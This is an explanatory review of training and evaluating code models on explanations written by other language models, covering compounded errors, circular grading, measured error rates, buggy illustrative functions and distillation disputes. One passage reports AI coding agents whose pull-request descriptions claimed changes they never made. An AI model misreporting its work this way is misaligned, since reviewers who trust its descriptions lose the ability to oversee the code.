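# Training code models on explanations written by language models: compounded errors and circular evaluation

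## The practice, the two concerns and the terms needed

Language models can explain code in ordinary English quickly and cheaply. Developers therefore have a model explain large amounts of code, then train another model, or the same one, on the explanations. Some also use the explanations as a test, grading a model by how well its explanation of a program matches the first model's.

An *explanation* is any natural-language text that describes what a piece of code does, how it works or why it fails, including one-line comments and step-by-step accounts of a program's execution. The *teacher* model writes the explanations and the *student* model learns from them, though one model can be both. *Synthetic data* is training or test material that comes from a model instead of a person. *Distillation* is training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs.

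### Code models and the stages of their training

A code model is a language model trained on a large amount of source code. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To write a program, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not run the program, although many current systems can run code as a separate step. A model that explains a function in one pass predicts text about the function without running it.

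A large survey of the field, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), divides training into pretraining and post-training. Pretraining starts from random parameters and a huge body of unlabelled text. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Comments in source files are part of that text. Developers often continue this stage on narrower material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained general-purpose GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site that hosts public software projects, to produce Codex, an early code model. Their paper calls this step fine-tuning, but under the survey's definitions it would be continued pretraining.

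Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees pairs of an input and a desired output. For an input x and an output made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The sum shrinks as the student gives more probability to the exact words of the desired output, whether or not those words are true. If a teacher wrote the output, the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's wording, including any mistakes.

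Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts instead of on example answers. The score is called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a program, the reward can come from running tests. An explanation cannot be run against tests, so its reward often has to come from a person, a model trained to predict people's preferences, or some indirect check.

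### Why explanations are in demand

Public code contains fewer explanations than developers would like. In *Code Needs Comments*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted the non-whitespace characters in a widely used collection of code in ten programming languages and found that comments made up 16.7% on average. Python had the highest share, at 21.9%, while PHP and TypeScript had about 12%. Some well-kept projects exceed 40%. The count includes every comment, useful or not, so the share that explains something must be smaller. Song and colleagues also had a model add comments to existing code, and models trained on the result scored better at writing programs.

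Hiring people to fill the gap is slow. Chen, Arthur and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs*, describe large-scale collection of human data as labour-intensive and expensive, and they list a dataset of 2.15 million code summaries written by ChatGPT. The available price comparison is for an easier task. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, cite a study in which people labelled 3,000 sentences from film reviews for $221 to $300 in about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3 produced 3,000 examples for $14.37 in about 46 minutes. The GPT-3 data was also worse, since a classifier trained on 6,000 of its examples reached 76% accuracy, against 88% with 3,000 human-labelled ones. Explaining code takes someone who can program, so the price gap is presumably wider there, though these figures cover only film reviews.

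People also want explanations for their own use, which is how the subject bears on human oversight of software. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and 42% said they used Claude every day to explain existing code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool, writes in *The Code Nobody Reads*, "Nobody reads eight times as much code carefully." He thinks other kinds of checking can replace much line-by-line reading.

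Records from public projects suggest the same, though they are noisy. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, though a person may have read some of these without leaving a record. Of the rest, AI reviewers alone handled 59%, people alone 10%, and both together 31%. The missing reviews also partly reflect which projects were sampled. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, the agents' requests received a recorded review slightly more often than the human ones. Among the reviewed requests in those repositories, people alone still reviewed only 8% of the agents' requests, compared with 25% of the human ones.

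Someone who doesn't read the code has to rely on its description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 1.7% of agent-written pull requests had descriptions that badly mismatched the code; some claimed changes that the agent had never made. That rate is low, but a reader who trusts the description can't tell which requests are affected. Producing code with a model's help doesn't fully prepare a person to catch errors in it either. In an experiment with 35 participants, described in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted faults in programs that the participants had just made. Participants found 11% more of the faults in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated by prompting, and they finished 20% faster. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026)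 describes a cycle in which developers find unfamiliar generated code tiring to analyse, so they rely on the model to understand it as well.

### One wrong explanation, followed through

Take a short Python function:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list it receives and returns the element at position `len(xs) // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down and positions count from zero. For `[3, 1, 2]` it returns 2, which is the median. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. As a side effect, `xs.sort()` also rearranges the caller's own list, so a list passed in as `[4, 1, 3, 2]` is `[1, 2, 3, 4]` afterwards. If, for example, the program uses position to match each number to a person in a second list, it will now match some numbers to the wrong people.

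A developer asks a teacher model what the function does, and the model outputs "returns the median". The function's name and its sorting step both suggest this answer, which is right about the value returned for every list of odd length. The developer stores the function and the answer as a training pair. Suppose the student gives the word "median" a probability of 0.2 after the words "returns the". That word then adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the quantity that training lowers. Once the student gives it a probability of 0.9, the word adds only about 0.11. The student now scores better on the measure used in training, but it is more likely to misdescribe this code and code like it. Developers can also reverse the pair, using the explanation as the request and the function as the answer. The student then learns to supply this faulty function to someone who asks for a median.

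Now the same developer needs a test of code understanding and reuses the stored answer as the *reference explanation*, the one treated as correct when scoring others. A second model answers the test question: "Returns the upper of the two middle values when the length is even, and sorts the list in place." This answer is correct. If the score is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, "Returns the median" gets three out of three and the correct answer gets two. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output, may do no better. If it is told to treat the reference as true, it may mark the correct answer wrong because that answer contradicts the reference.

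### The two concerns

The median example contains two separate problems, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

One concern is that errors compound through training. A mistake in a single explanation becomes a tendency in the student model, which may then write explanations for the next model. As a toy calculation, suppose each generation spoils 5% of the explanations that were still correct and repairs none. After five generations, about 77% (0.95⁵) remain correct. Real training need not follow that curve, because scattered mistakes can partly cancel out across many examples and a student can outdo its teacher. For example, the model that Song and colleagues trained on generated comments was better at writing code than the model that had written the comments. A mistake that the teacher makes every time it sees a certain pattern is harder to correct, since the training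 data contains nothing to offset it. In the extreme case, called *model collapse*, repeated training on model output leads to a loss of both accuracy and variety.

The other concern is *circular evaluation*, in which the test questions, the right answers or the grades come from the same model as the training data, or from a related one. The score then measures agreement with that model. A test can be circular even if every explanation from the teacher is correct. Its scores would then be accurate, but nobody could learn that from the scores. Errors can also compound without circular evaluation, and then an *outside check*, one whose rule does not depend on the model in training, may expose them. In this example, running the function on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is enough to expose the error. The two problems are worse together. If a student has learned the wrong explanation "returns the median" and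 the test's answer key contains the same explanation, the student's score goes up because it learned the mistake.

A related failure is *overfitting to synthetic model interactions*, in which the student learns its teacher's habits of explanation instead of how code behaves. Overfitting usually means fitting the training examples so closely that performance drops on new ones, and developers detect it by testing on examples held back from training. That test is weak if the same teacher wrote the held-back explanations, because a student that has learned only the teacher's habits will still do well on them. A better test is to rename the function `f`, or replace `// 2` with `// 3`, and check whether the explanation matches what the code does. A student that still answers "returns the median" after the second change has learned something about names and sorting but little about this function.

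### Measuring generated code: pass@k

Most of the numbers in this literature come from having models write code, because code can be run. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. Drawing exactly k programs and noting whether one passes gives an erratic figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

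pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice of k contains no working program.

With n = 5 programs of which c = 2 pass, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. Three of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Computing 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 from the observed success rate of 0.4 gives too low a figure on average, because it treats the two draws as if the same program could come up twice. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.4. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves with a single program, and most comparisons use this figure. The score can depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred.

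Those problems make up HumanEval, a 2021 set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short crowd-sourced Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. The best models now exceed 95% on HumanEval, but many of the experiments on synthetic data still report results on both benchmarks.

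A pass on either benchmark is an outside check on a program but only indirect evidence about explanations. The largest model that Austin and colleagues tried in 2021 could solve 59.6% of the MBPP problems, yet even their best models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input. Tests also catch only errors in the behavior they exercise. If all three tests for a problem about computing a median used lists of odd length, the function above would pass them. A test with a list of even length would expose the wrong value, but no test would catch the reordering unless it checked the caller's list after the call.

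## How a model's explanations become training data

Developers add a model's explanation to training data as a comment in a source file, as a request placed before the code that fulfills it, or as part of a conversation about the code. If the explanation is in the desired output, the model being trained learns to write similar explanations. If it is in the request, the model learns to produce the attached code for similar requests, so any error in the explanation becomes an error about what that code is for.

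### Comments inserted into existing code

In 2024, Song and colleagues trained models on the same files with and without generated comments. The models are small and old by current standards, but this comparison makes the result unusually easy to interpret.

The researchers had GPT-4 add comments to source files in ten programming languages, then screened the output by hand, which left 4,394 examples. Some of these files had nothing worth explaining, such as a bare list of imports, so their target output was only an end-of-text marker. The researchers combined the examples with two general sets of coding instructions and used them to fine-tune CodeLlama-7B, an open code model from Meta. The resulting model was cheap enough to use for commenting millions of files.

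Song and colleagues then ran the comment writer on a public collection of 12.8 million Python files. Models often drop or alter code when told to add comments to it, so this one was allowed to write only the comments. Software checks the first few tokens of each output line to see whether the model has begun a comment or a line of code. The model finishes any comment it begins, but if it begins a line of code, the software copies in the next line of the original file instead. This leaves the code unchanged, so any new error must be in a comment.

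The model that wrote the comments could reject a file by producing the end marker. Song and colleagues also discarded results that were in the wrong format or whose length differed from the original's by more than 100%. About half the files, 6.54 million, remained, and comments rose from 23% to 38% of their characters.

None of these steps tests whether a comment is true. In an example from the paper's appendix, a short program hands out sweets to prisoners in a circle, but the model's comments describe prisoners waiting to be executed, one per minute. Song and colleagues present this as a failure to follow the instruction, because the model wrote an essay instead of annotating the code. The essay also misdescribes the program, and a rule about format or length doesn't test for that.

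Even so, the generated comments helped on one of the two benchmarks. After further training on the 6.54 million original files, CodeLlama-7B scored 33.54% pass@1 on HumanEval and 44.80% on MBPP. When trained instead on the same files with generated comments, it scored 39.02% and 43.00%. The model with comments therefore solved nine more problems on HumanEval and, assuming the usual test portion of 500, nine fewer on MBPP. Both scores measure the code the model generates, not the generated explanations in its training data.

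The gains were larger for Llama 2, a general model that was much weaker at programming. After training on the original Python collection, it scored 17.07% on HumanEval and 20.40% on MBPP. With generated comments in the files that passed the filters and the other files unchanged, it scored 23.17% and 29.20%. Removing every human comment had lowered its scores by only about one point on each benchmark, so the generated comments helped the model far more than the human ones. Some of this gain is probably ordinary distillation, because the comments came from a stronger code model that had learned from GPT-4's examples.

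Other results in the paper are less encouraging. CodeLlama scored 32.32% on HumanEval whether it was trained on the same mixture of commented and untouched files or on the original collection. After a final round of instruction tuning, the CodeLlama trained on commented files scored lower on HumanEval than the one trained on the original collection (65.85% against 66.46%) but higher on MBPP (58.60% against 55.80%). Song and colleagues also repeated the process with the improved model writing the comments, but they saw "only marginal improvements" and did not report the numbers.

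Generated descriptions also differ from human ones in length and wording. *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers* (2026) compares them with docstrings, the short descriptions that Python programmers write at the top of a function. The human docstrings averaged about 13 tokens and shared 23% of their words with names in the code, while the generated descriptions averaged about 48 tokens and shared 5%. In one case, the code and its docstring used "recommendation" and "metric", and the model wrote "suggestion" and "score". A longer description in different words gives the student model more to learn from, but it also contains more claims that could be wrong, and simply comparing its words with those in the code won't reveal which ones are.

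### Descriptions used as requests

The same kind of description can serve as a request, with the code as its answer. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InverseCoder*, call their version Inverse-Instruct. It starts from 111,183 coding requests with answers by GPT-4 and proceeds as follows:

1. Wu and colleagues fine-tune a base model, for example CodeLlama-Python-7B, on the GPT-4 data. The resulting model acts as the teacher.
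2. They extract the code from GPT-4's answers and drop the prose around it. If an answer has several blocks of code, they keep only the first, since the later ones are usually tests or usage examples.
3. The teacher summarises what each piece of code does, in the form of a request for that code. It writes ten such requests per piece.
4. The teacher then sees each request together with the code and judges whether the code answers it correctly. Only the highest-scoring request stays.
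5. The base model trains on the 90,363 new pairs and afterwards on the original GPT-4 data.

The score in step 4 is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are the raw values that the model assigns to "YES" and "NO" as the first word of its verdict. If a is 2 and b is 0, the score is about 0.88. This is a *self-check*, a test of quality in which a model scores its own output. It also only ranks the candidates. If all ten requests misdescribe the code, the one the teacher rates highest still goes into the training data.

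Wu and colleagues chose this direction because they believe code models describe code better than they write it. They tested this on 378 short Python problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Their two models solved 62.4% and 70.2% of the problems when they wrote code from the problem descriptions. Each model then described the correct code, and GPT-4 wrote a new program from that description alone. These programs passed the original tests for 74.3% and 79.0% of the problems. On a sample of 30 problems, people wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, and the pass rates were 86.7% and 80.0%.

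This supports the belief, but the evidence is imperfect. GPT-4 is a better programmer than either model and may have guessed what a vague description meant, and Wu and colleagues excluded the problems for which GPT-4 returned no executable code. Even with those advantages, GPT-4 failed to produce a working program from 21% to 26% of the descriptions, though some of those failures must have been due to its own mistakes rather than the descriptions.

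The retrained models improved in every comparison on HumanEval and MBPP. The version based on CodeLlama-Python-7B rose from 72.6% to 76.2% on HumanEval and from 69.3% to 70.6% on MBPP, and the gains for two other base models were similar. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement, which is fair for the new requests, but GPT-4 wrote all the code in the pairs.

A wrong description in this design can spoil code that has nothing wrong with it. Consider this function:

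```python
def latest(events):
    seen = {}
    for e in events:
        seen[e.id] = e
    return list(seen.values())
```

The function keeps only the last event for each `id`, because each new event overwrites any earlier one with the same `id`. A program needs this behavior if later events are corrections. Suppose the teacher turns this into the request "Remove duplicate events, keeping the first of each." The function has no bug and will pass any test written for its original purpose, but it is the wrong answer to this request, and the student learns to give it to people who want the first event. Running the code can't reveal the problem unless someone also writes a test from the request that checks which of two events with the same `id` comes back.

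OSS-Instruct, introduced in *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also begins with existing code but doesn't use it as the answer. Wei and colleagues took between one and fifteen consecutive lines from each of 80,000 public files and asked ChatGPT to write a programming problem inspired by them, along with a solution. A single line of shell script might lead to a complete Python exercise. The borrowed lines add variety, but the solution can't be checked against them, so a mismatch between problem and solution can come from an error in either one.

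Wei and colleagues removed duplicates and problems that overlapped with common benchmarks. They kept flawed examples, including incomplete solutions, because they thought a model could still learn from them. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-Python-7B on the resulting 75,000 problem-solution pairs raised its HumanEval score from 37.8% to 60.4%.

Wei and colleagues also trained the model on an equal number of human-written comments paired with the functions they describe. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the model scored 34.1% both before and after training on those pairs, compared with 55.5% after training on the ChatGPT pairs. The human pairs lowered its score on a benchmark covering other programming languages. They suspect that the human comments often didn't match their functions. If so, human comments are a weak standard for judging generated ones. The two sets of pairs also contain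 different code, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

A further test used a weaker teacher, Mixtral, which scored 39.6% on HumanEval+. A student trained on 20,000 of its pairs scored 55.5%. Wei and colleagues think the data brings out abilities the student already had from pretraining, which would explain how it outscored its teacher.

*On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (Kuang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of improving training data and similarly found that having a strong model write new data gave the largest gains in correctness. Pass@1 rose by a relative 12% on MBPP and by 61% and 74% on two sets of harder problems, but the resulting code was about 5% worse on a measure of maintainability. This category includes methods that generate code as well as methods that generate descriptions, so the gains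 are weak evidence about the effect of explanations alone.

### Generated conversations

Developers usually need several exchanges to settle a question about code, and training sets now imitate these longer discussions. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an early example, Code-Feedback (2024). Its 68,000 interactions combine a model's comments on a program with the results of running it. Current sets are several hundred times larger.

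*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026), from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, builds its dataset from 12.6 million source files in 15 programming languages. One open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, does nearly all the writing. For each file, it first writes 10 to 15 requests that a developer might make, such as explaining a function, finding a bug or adding a feature, with instructions to mention actual parts of the file in every request. The model then answers the requests. Some requests are also rewritten as harder variants, which brings the total to 265 million pairs of requests and answers. The same model then scores the requests from 0 to 9 for validity, difficulty and training value, and about 62 million pairs pass.

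The model then extends the harder pairs into conversations. It plays the developer, looks for a gap in the previous answer and asks a follow-up question about it, then switches roles and answers. Gupta and colleagues produced 31 million conversations, averaging 3.6 rounds each and totaling 150 billion tokens.

The scoring step applies to the requests, but Gupta and colleagues describe no comparable filter for the answers, which contain the explanations. They run code for two other parts of the collection. One is a set of short programming exercises, and running them eliminated about 28%. That figure can't be applied to the conversations, where the tasks are different, but it shows how often the same family of models can make errors that running the code reveals. The other part pairs programs with records of their execution, including the values of variables and the branches taken, so the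 student model gets an account of the program's behaviour that doesn't depend on another model's guess.

Later turns in a conversation can also build on an earlier mistake. Suppose the first answer wrongly says that `latest` keeps the first event for each `id`. The simulated developer asks for a test, and the next answer gives one that expects the first event. A third turn then changes the function to pass that test. The student model is then trained on three passages that agree with each other but are wrong about the original code. The search for gaps might catch the error earlier, but the model that made the error also does the search, so it may miss it.

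In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues showed how strongly a student can pick up its teacher's habits. They had the teacher model rewrite source files in a cleaner style, so the result concerns generated code rather than explanations. Training on the rewritten files instead of the raw ones raised the student's HumanEval score from 28.7% to 40.9% but lowered its MBPP score from 58.7% to 5.6%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to renamed functions. Some MBPP problems require function names with irregular capital letters, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, and the student changes these to the standard lower-case style, so the tests can't find the function. This would explain a loss of nine tenths of the score only if the student renamed functions on most problems.

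The teacher's consistency seems to matter, whatever the exact mechanism. Gupta and colleagues also had a much smaller model, Google's gemma-3-1b, rewrite the Python files, and the student trained on those rewrites scored 57.7% on MBPP with almost the same HumanEval result. The weaker teacher preserved more of the original variety. Training on an equal mix of raw code and rewritten files also restored the MBPP score, to 60.3%, but lost most of the gain on HumanEval.

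### What developers of current models report

Model-written text about code is now routinely used in pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives an unusually full account, because NVIDIA released most of the data along with the model. NVIDIA gave its source files to Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, which wrote question-and-answer pairs, student-teacher dialogues, and code-review discussions. Qwen3 also rewrote all of NVIDIA's raw Python files. NVIDIA checked the rewritten code for syntax errors and ran Pylint, a program that flags poor style and likely bugs. The report describes no equivalent check on the dialogues.

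Other developers then took up the NVIDIA data, and two of them published exact shares:

- In *dQwen3.5* (2026), student-teacher dialogues supply 7% of the training tokens, rewritten code 6%, question answering 4% and code review 3%. The developers also tested the solutions in a separate set of coding exercises, which makes up another 10%, against the examples in their descriptions.
- In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), question answering supplies 1.8% of the training tokens, rewritten code 0.7%, code review 0.6% and student-teacher dialogues 0.2%. The percentages are small because most of this model's data isn't code. The three kinds that discuss code still come to nearly a fifth of its code portion.

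JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses a wider range of material. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) lists code summaries, commit messages (short notes that describe a change), task descriptions, question answering, code review and "educational explanations". It doesn't give a share for each, but code of all kinds rises from 23% of the data in the first phase of pretraining to 42% in the second and 59% in the last. The small summary and commit-message sets appear in all three phases, and JetBrains allows up to four passes over any dataset. It saves generated code reviews for the last phase because, according to the report, the model is most sensitive to data quality then. A false statement in those sets would therefore reach the model repeatedly or during its most sensitive phase.

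Some developers try to limit what the teacher can invent. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's large coding model writes question-and-answer pairs from web pages and may decline if a page is too poor or incoherent. Alibaba also restricts rewriting to changes that preserve the original content. *Key-Augmented Neural Triggers for Knowledge Sharing* (2025) generates 164,508 pairs directly from source code, with questions such as "What does this function return?", on the grounds that human comments are often outdated or missing. The paper says this "guarantees high alignment" between the training data and the code. It does make the questions relevant to the code, but the answers are still a model's reading of that code and can be wrong, as in the median example.

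The same few teacher models recur, partly for legal reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that SwallowCode, an existing set of rewritten Python files, raised coding scores more than the other ready-made sets it considered. But Meta's Llama models had written SwallowCode and their restrictive licence applied, so the Olmo team had a Qwen model rewrite the files again. *EngGPT2* (2026) used another NVIDIA set, written largely by Qwen and DeepSeek models, and notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on it must meet the requirements of both licences. These licence terms leave a record of which models were the teachers. Students from different companies may have learned from the same text, so one teacher's mistakes could spread widely.

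### Training on a competitor's outputs

In other cases the student's developer doesn't name the teacher. Several US companies prohibit competitors from training on their models' outputs, and during 2026 they alleged violations on an increasingly large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when companies apply it to their own models. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba.

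In September, the US government also accused six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls it the core of their development strategy and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied from. Anthropic named seven laboratories the same month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, reports that one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges and that Xiaomi replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude. Laboratories can also buy conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct access. He also reports that China has threatened countermeasures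 if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

These figures come from competitors and from a government with a stake in the dispute. They count exchanges rather than training examples, and they don't show how many of those exchanges contained explanations of code. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

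The agencies say that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models, and Qwen models wrote much of the openly shared data described above. If the versions that wrote it had learned from Claude or GPT, some of the explanations used to train a European or American open model would derive from those systems through at least one intermediate model, with no record of the link. Someone who then chose Claude or GPT to grade that open model, believing the two to be unrelated, could not discover the connection from the published documentation.

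## How often the explanations are wrong, and in what ways

Published error rates for generated explanations range from about 2% to more than half. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted: wrong lines, summaries with at least one wrong statement, or faults in the code that the explanation omitted. The models also differ in age, and only a few measurements cover recent ones.

### Measured rates

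In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) examined 20 explanations that Codex had written for four programs and found 117 of their 174 lines correct, or 67.2%. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, cite the other 32.8% as how often Codex explained code incorrectly, but it is the share of lines that were wrong. The explanations of one program had no wrong lines, while those of two others repeated the same mistakes every time. Codex is long obsolete, so the rate is mainly of historical interest.

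*ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger count for the next generation of open models. It covers 411 summaries of Java methods from GitHub, written by seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Eight Java experts checked each summary's descriptions of the variables, functions and other elements in the code. They found that 303 of the 9,933 descriptions (3.1%) were wrong, and that 130 summaries (31.6%) contained at least one wrong description. The errors tended to cluster in the same summaries. If they had been scattered at random, about half the summaries would have contained at least one.

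In the most recent measurement, *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) took 50 short, human-written Python programs and made three altered versions of each, for example by deleting a statement or changing a constant. A model explained the original and the altered version in separate sessions, and one of the researchers compared the two explanations and recorded whether they revealed the change. GPT-4's explanations revealed 74 of the 150 changes (49.3%), and GPT-5.2's revealed 128 (85.3%).

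The remaining 15% is GPT-5.2's failure rate on programs that were deliberately given a fault, often in a well-known algorithm, and not its error rate on ordinary code. An explanation could miss the fault by being too general, even if it said nothing false. But most of these programs were single functions, which are easier. In a separate test with 324 changes to 12 programs, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 33.3% for single classes and 17.3% for multi-threaded systems, in which several parts of a program run at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

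The course study by Zhang and colleagues tested a related skill, answering conceptual questions. They gave nine models 50 questions about OCaml, a less common programming language, on topics such as variable scope and the order in which expressions are evaluated. They put each question to each model five times and graded the answers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini earned the top grade for 80.0% of its answers, GPT-4o for 58.4% and the small Llama 3.1 8B for 16.8%. Correct but wordy answers did not earn the top grade. About 4.8% of o3-mini's answers, 28.0% of GPT-4o's and 73.6% of Llama's received grades of "developing" or below, which cover misunderstandings, gaps and unclear answers.

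### Kinds of error

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, had three annotators look for errors in 300 summaries of Python and Java functions by Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4. Of the errors they found, 35% misdescribed what the code does, 33% added a purpose or context that the code doesn't support, 15% were wrong types and 14% were wrong names. The paper doesn't report what share of the summaries contained an error, but the researchers found too few errors in ordinary summaries to test an error detector properly, so they had ChatGPT write deliberately faulty ones.

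Sorting the errors by how they arise is more useful for predicting what a student model will learn from them. A common one is to describe what the code should do instead of what it does. A heap is a data structure that keeps its smallest element at position 0, and Khatib and colleagues changed a method so that it returned the last element instead:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
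        return None
    return self.heap[-1]   # originally self.heap[0]
```

GPT-4 said that both versions of the method return the smallest element in the heap. Likewise, when the researchers deleted the line that advances an index in merge sort, GPT-4 still described the index advancing. Merge sort appears in many textbooks and repositories, and the model seems to have described the usual version.

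*Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) reports that, under some conditions, a model's summary of buggy code can help the model repair the bug, because the summary recovers the intended behaviour. In training data, though, such a summary pairs faulty code with a description of correct code. GPT-5.2 often avoids this problem by describing both the intended and the actual behaviour. In more than 48% of the cases where its explanation revealed the planted change, it also called the code wrong, with words such as "bug" or "will crash".

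Models can also trust a name over the code beneath it. One Java method in the collection by Maharaj and colleagues amounts to this:

```java
int getJobID(String jobName) {
    return -1;
}
```

IBM's Granite-20B explained that one method connects to a database and tries to retrieve the job's ID. Old comments can also lead to wrong explanations. Another method had a commented-out search pattern for pairs such as `name=value;`, while its live code searched for single words. Llama 3 70B described the input as name-value pairs.

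Other explanations are right about the main result but omit an edge case or a side effect, as in the median example. Python has a well-known trap of this sort:

```python
def add_tag(tag, tags=[]):
    tags.append(tag)
    return tags
```

An explanation of `add_tag` that says only "adds the tag to a list and returns it" leaves out that Python creates the default list only once. As a result, `add_tag("a")` returns `["a"]`, and a later call to `add_tag("b")` returns `["a", "b"]` rather than `["b"]`. Of the 22 changes that GPT-5.2's explanations failed to reveal, 12 removed, repeated or moved a statement and only four changed a value, which suggests that the order and effects of statements are still harder to report than constants.

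Some explanations describe operations that don't exist:

```java
public String getString(int columnPosition)
        throws SQLException {
    return (String) resultSet.getObject(columnPosition);
}
```

Granite-20B generated an explanation in which a method first checks whether `resultSet` is null and throws an exception if it is, but the method contains no such check. The declaration that the method can throw an `SQLException` probably led the model to add one. Invented purposes are harder to refute than invented operations. For example, a function's own code may neither confirm nor contradict the claim that it "supports the monthly billing process".

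Finally, an explanation can be true and say too little. The function below belongs to an algorithm that sorts items into groups, and it should return the item that represents a group:

```python
def find(parent, i):
    if parent[i] == i:
        return             # originally return i
    return find(parent, parent[i])
```

Without the `i`, the function returns nothing and the rest of the program breaks. GPT-4's explanation of both versions was that if `i` is its own parent, it is the root. This is true of both, so a check for false statements would pass it. But a student model trained on the pair learns nothing about the return value, which is what matters here.

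### Changing names and comments

Renaming experiments show how much these explanations depend on the names in the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the names in functions without changing their behaviour. One version used neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names borrowed from an unrelated function. The model then chose between the correct description and the description of the function that supplied the borrowed names. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

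| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral names made almost no difference to three of the four models, so those models could use the code's structure alone to tell the two descriptions apart. With misleading names, they chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time, even though the structure was unchanged. When the models wrote their own summaries, the wording shifted towards the function the names came from but stayed closer to the correct description. Neither different prompts nor fine-tuning removed the effect. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

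The effect was small in a further test, in which Shen and colleagues gave only one variable a misleading name and asked for its type where nearby code settled the answer. Accuracy changed by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes rose. Names seem to mislead models most when the question is about purpose, which an explanation usually has to convey.

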